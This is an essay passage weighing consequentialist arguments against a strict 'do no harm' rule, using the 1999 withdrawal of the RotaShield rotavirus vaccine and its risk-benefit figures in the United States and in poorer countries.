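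Smart accepts that a sailor who might have made a slip could reasonably trust the tables, and that a man thinking about divorce might do better to follow ordinary morality, because he is likely to exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. So the error model is not an objection to Smart's view, but it does show that feeling sure isn't enough to justify breaking the rule, because the agent in the model feels sure every time she breaks it. A sailor can check his earlier calculations against where the ship reached land. If they were nearly always right, he should trust his calculations over the tables.

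A secret promise is a harder case. Smart imagines promising a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart concludes that the hospital should get it, although he expects he would keep the promise himself. Rawls discusses a similar promise from a son to his dying father. If the practice of promising allowed the son to reconsider, dying people could no longer get the assurance that many of them want. That is a good reason to keep such promises, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that has never promised to keep using the 60% drug.

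Rule consequentialists face a further version of Smart's charge. If they choose rules for their good results, it seems incoherent to follow one when the result is worse. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* cites the philosopher Wiland, who finds following the rule in such cases "rather arbitrary". Hooker answers that he accepts his theory because it fits our considered beliefs about right and wrong better than its rivals do, not because he starts from a commitment to produce the best results. Someone who supports "do no harm" only because it saves lives can't give that answer, and has to break the rule whenever following it would clearly lead to more deaths.

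### Whether a rule against harm is the one to keep

Most of these arguments support having some stable rule, and "do no harm" is only one candidate. A hospital could instead always use the drug with the higher survival rate in a large trial. Patients could know this rule in advance, and it would treat similar patients alike and take little time to apply.

The weighted rule does worse on each count. Its result depends on how many patients the new drug would kill, which a trial leaves uncertain, and on which drug the hospital already uses. Two careful committees could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same trial, and similar patients could get different drugs. The strict rule is more predictable, because a hospital can seldom show that a new drug harms nobody and so will nearly always keep the old one. However, a policy of always choosing the newest drug would be just as predictable.

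The argument from error gives a cautious rule more support. Inventors and manufacturers often overrate new treatments, so a hospital that demands a large benefit before switching may avoid some mistakes. But a harm weight is a poor way to correct for this. After a trial of a million patients, the survival rates would be almost certain, yet a hospital with a harm weight of 2 would still refuse to replace the 60% drug with an independent one that saved 74%. The hospital would do better to demand strong evidence before any switch and relax its caution once it has that evidence. The argument from error gives the rule no support in Russian roulette, because the odds are known.

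The need for trust is sometimes a reason to adopt a specific rule against harm. Patients would avoid a hospital whose surgeons might kill one person to give his organs to five others, even if the surgeons never miscalculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "Don't harm innocent others" among the rules that would probably have the best results. But patients have no similar reason to fear a hospital that switches to a drug with a better survival rate, and they might well avoid one that refuses to switch.

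Vaccines are less clear-cut. Parents may be more frightened when a vaccine makes one healthy child ill than when several children catch the disease, partly because of omission bias. If one such case makes parents refuse other vaccines, even an official who only wants to save lives has a reason to treat it as especially serious. The official doesn't need a harm weight for this, because a standard utility already counts the deaths that follow from lost trust.

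### The withdrawal of RotaShield

American officials faced a decision of this kind in 1999. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against it, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported that 15 vaccinated infants had intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing vaccination, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distributing the vaccine, according to the CDC notice *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. In October the agency's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine, and Wyeth took RotaShield off the market.

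CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that earlier trials found 5 cases of intussusception among 10,054 infants who received one of several candidate vaccines, and 1 case among 4,633 who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been chance. Later investigations found that the risk was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose of RotaShield. Overall, the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. Genome Biology (2004) gives 1 in 10,000 as the consensus and reports that many epidemiologists thought the true rate was lower.

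About 4 million children were born in the United States each year, so vaccinating all of them would have caused roughly 400 to 800 cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, annually. Almost all children recover from it with prompt treatment. Rotavirus put more than 50,000 children in the hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. In trials, the vaccine had prevented nearly all hospital stays for rotavirus. If 1 case of intussusception in 100 were fatal, the vaccine would have killed 4 to 8 children a year and probably saved more.

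On these figures, even the weighted rule with *w* = 2 would probably have allowed the vaccine, but officials didn't have all of them at the time. MIT Technology Review reports that the first estimate was 1 obstruction in every 2,500 children, and that the best estimate fell to 1 in 10,000 about a year later. At the higher rate, the vaccine would have caused 1,600 obstructions a year and, with the same fatality rate, 16 deaths, which is much closer to the number of deaths from rotavirus. CDC also cited a belief that oral rehydration, which replaces lost fluid and salts, could prevent most severe complications of the disease.

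Concern for public confidence in vaccination also significantly shaped the decision, at a time when several other vaccines were already controversial. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) bases this finding on committee transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers. People still cite the withdrawal as evidence that safety monitoring works, but *A qualitative assessment of factors influencing acceptance of a new rotavirus vaccine* warns that such an abrupt and well-publicized withdrawal could make people less willing to accept the vaccine's successor. It is therefore hard to say whether the withdrawal increased trust overall.

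### The same vaccine in poorer countries

The balance of risks and benefits was very different in Africa and Asia, where rotavirus killed about 500,000 young children a year. The US advisory committee warned that its decision might not apply where the disease was more common.

About 110 million children were born in Africa and Asia each year around 2000. If all of them had received RotaShield, one or two obstructions per 10,000 would have meant roughly 11,000 to 22,000 cases a year. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*, a study from a hospital in Burkina Faso, gives a death rate of up to 25% for the condition in developing countries. At that rate, the vaccine would have killed roughly 2,750 to 5,500 children a year. If it had prevented half of the rotavirus deaths, it would have saved 250,000. Even a physician with a harm weight of 40 would have approved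 the vaccine, but the strict rule would have forbidden it.

One objection to using RotaShield abroad was that it would be a double standard to give poor children a vaccine that American officials had rejected as too dangerous. But a single standard, such as requiring a vaccine to prevent far more serious illness and death than it causes, can rule out a vaccine in one country and require it in another. The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued that the benefits of testing RotaShield in developing countries far outweighed the small risk of intussusception, and *Human-animal chimeras for vaccine development* endorses his argument.

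The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about a later trial in India, where researchers gave some infants a placebo although effective rotavirus vaccines already existed. It argued that nobody would have permitted such a trial in the United States. Poor children went unprotected in that trial because of the double standard, and in the RotaShield case because other countries followed the American decision.

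### What the delay cost

Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, think that withdrawing RotaShield was prudent for the United States, but that the failure to test and use it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* says that two replacement vaccines arrived in 2006, "seven years and several million deaths later".

These figures probably overstate how many lives RotaShield would have saved. At 500,000 deaths a year, rotavirus killed about 3.5 million children in seven years, but no vaccine would have reached all of them or worked every time. If RotaShield had reached a fifth of the children at risk and prevented half of the deaths among them, it would have saved 50,000 lives a year, or 350,000 over the seven years. Even that may be too high. Bhan and Green report that no low-income country had added either replacement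 to its national program by July 2011, five years after they became available. Cost and weak health systems would have delayed RotaShield as well.

The replacements also caused harm. Neither vaccine showed an increased risk of intussusception in trials with more than 60,000 infants each, but later studies found that one of them, Rotarix, caused about one case for every 51,000 infants vaccinated in Mexico and one for every 68,000 in Brazil. It also prevented 80,000 hospital stays and 1,300 deaths in the two countries. The World Health Organization had recommended in 2009 that every national immunization program include rotavirus vaccines, and 81 countries had introduced them by May 2016, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The strict rule would have forbidden all of them to do so.

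Bhan and Green quote a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial that also judged that RotaShield's benefits would probably have outweighed its risks. They add that the figures don't show how much risk would make a vaccine unacceptable. In their view, that depends on how common the disease is and whether a safer alternative exists, so a vaccine that one country rightly rejects could still be right for another.
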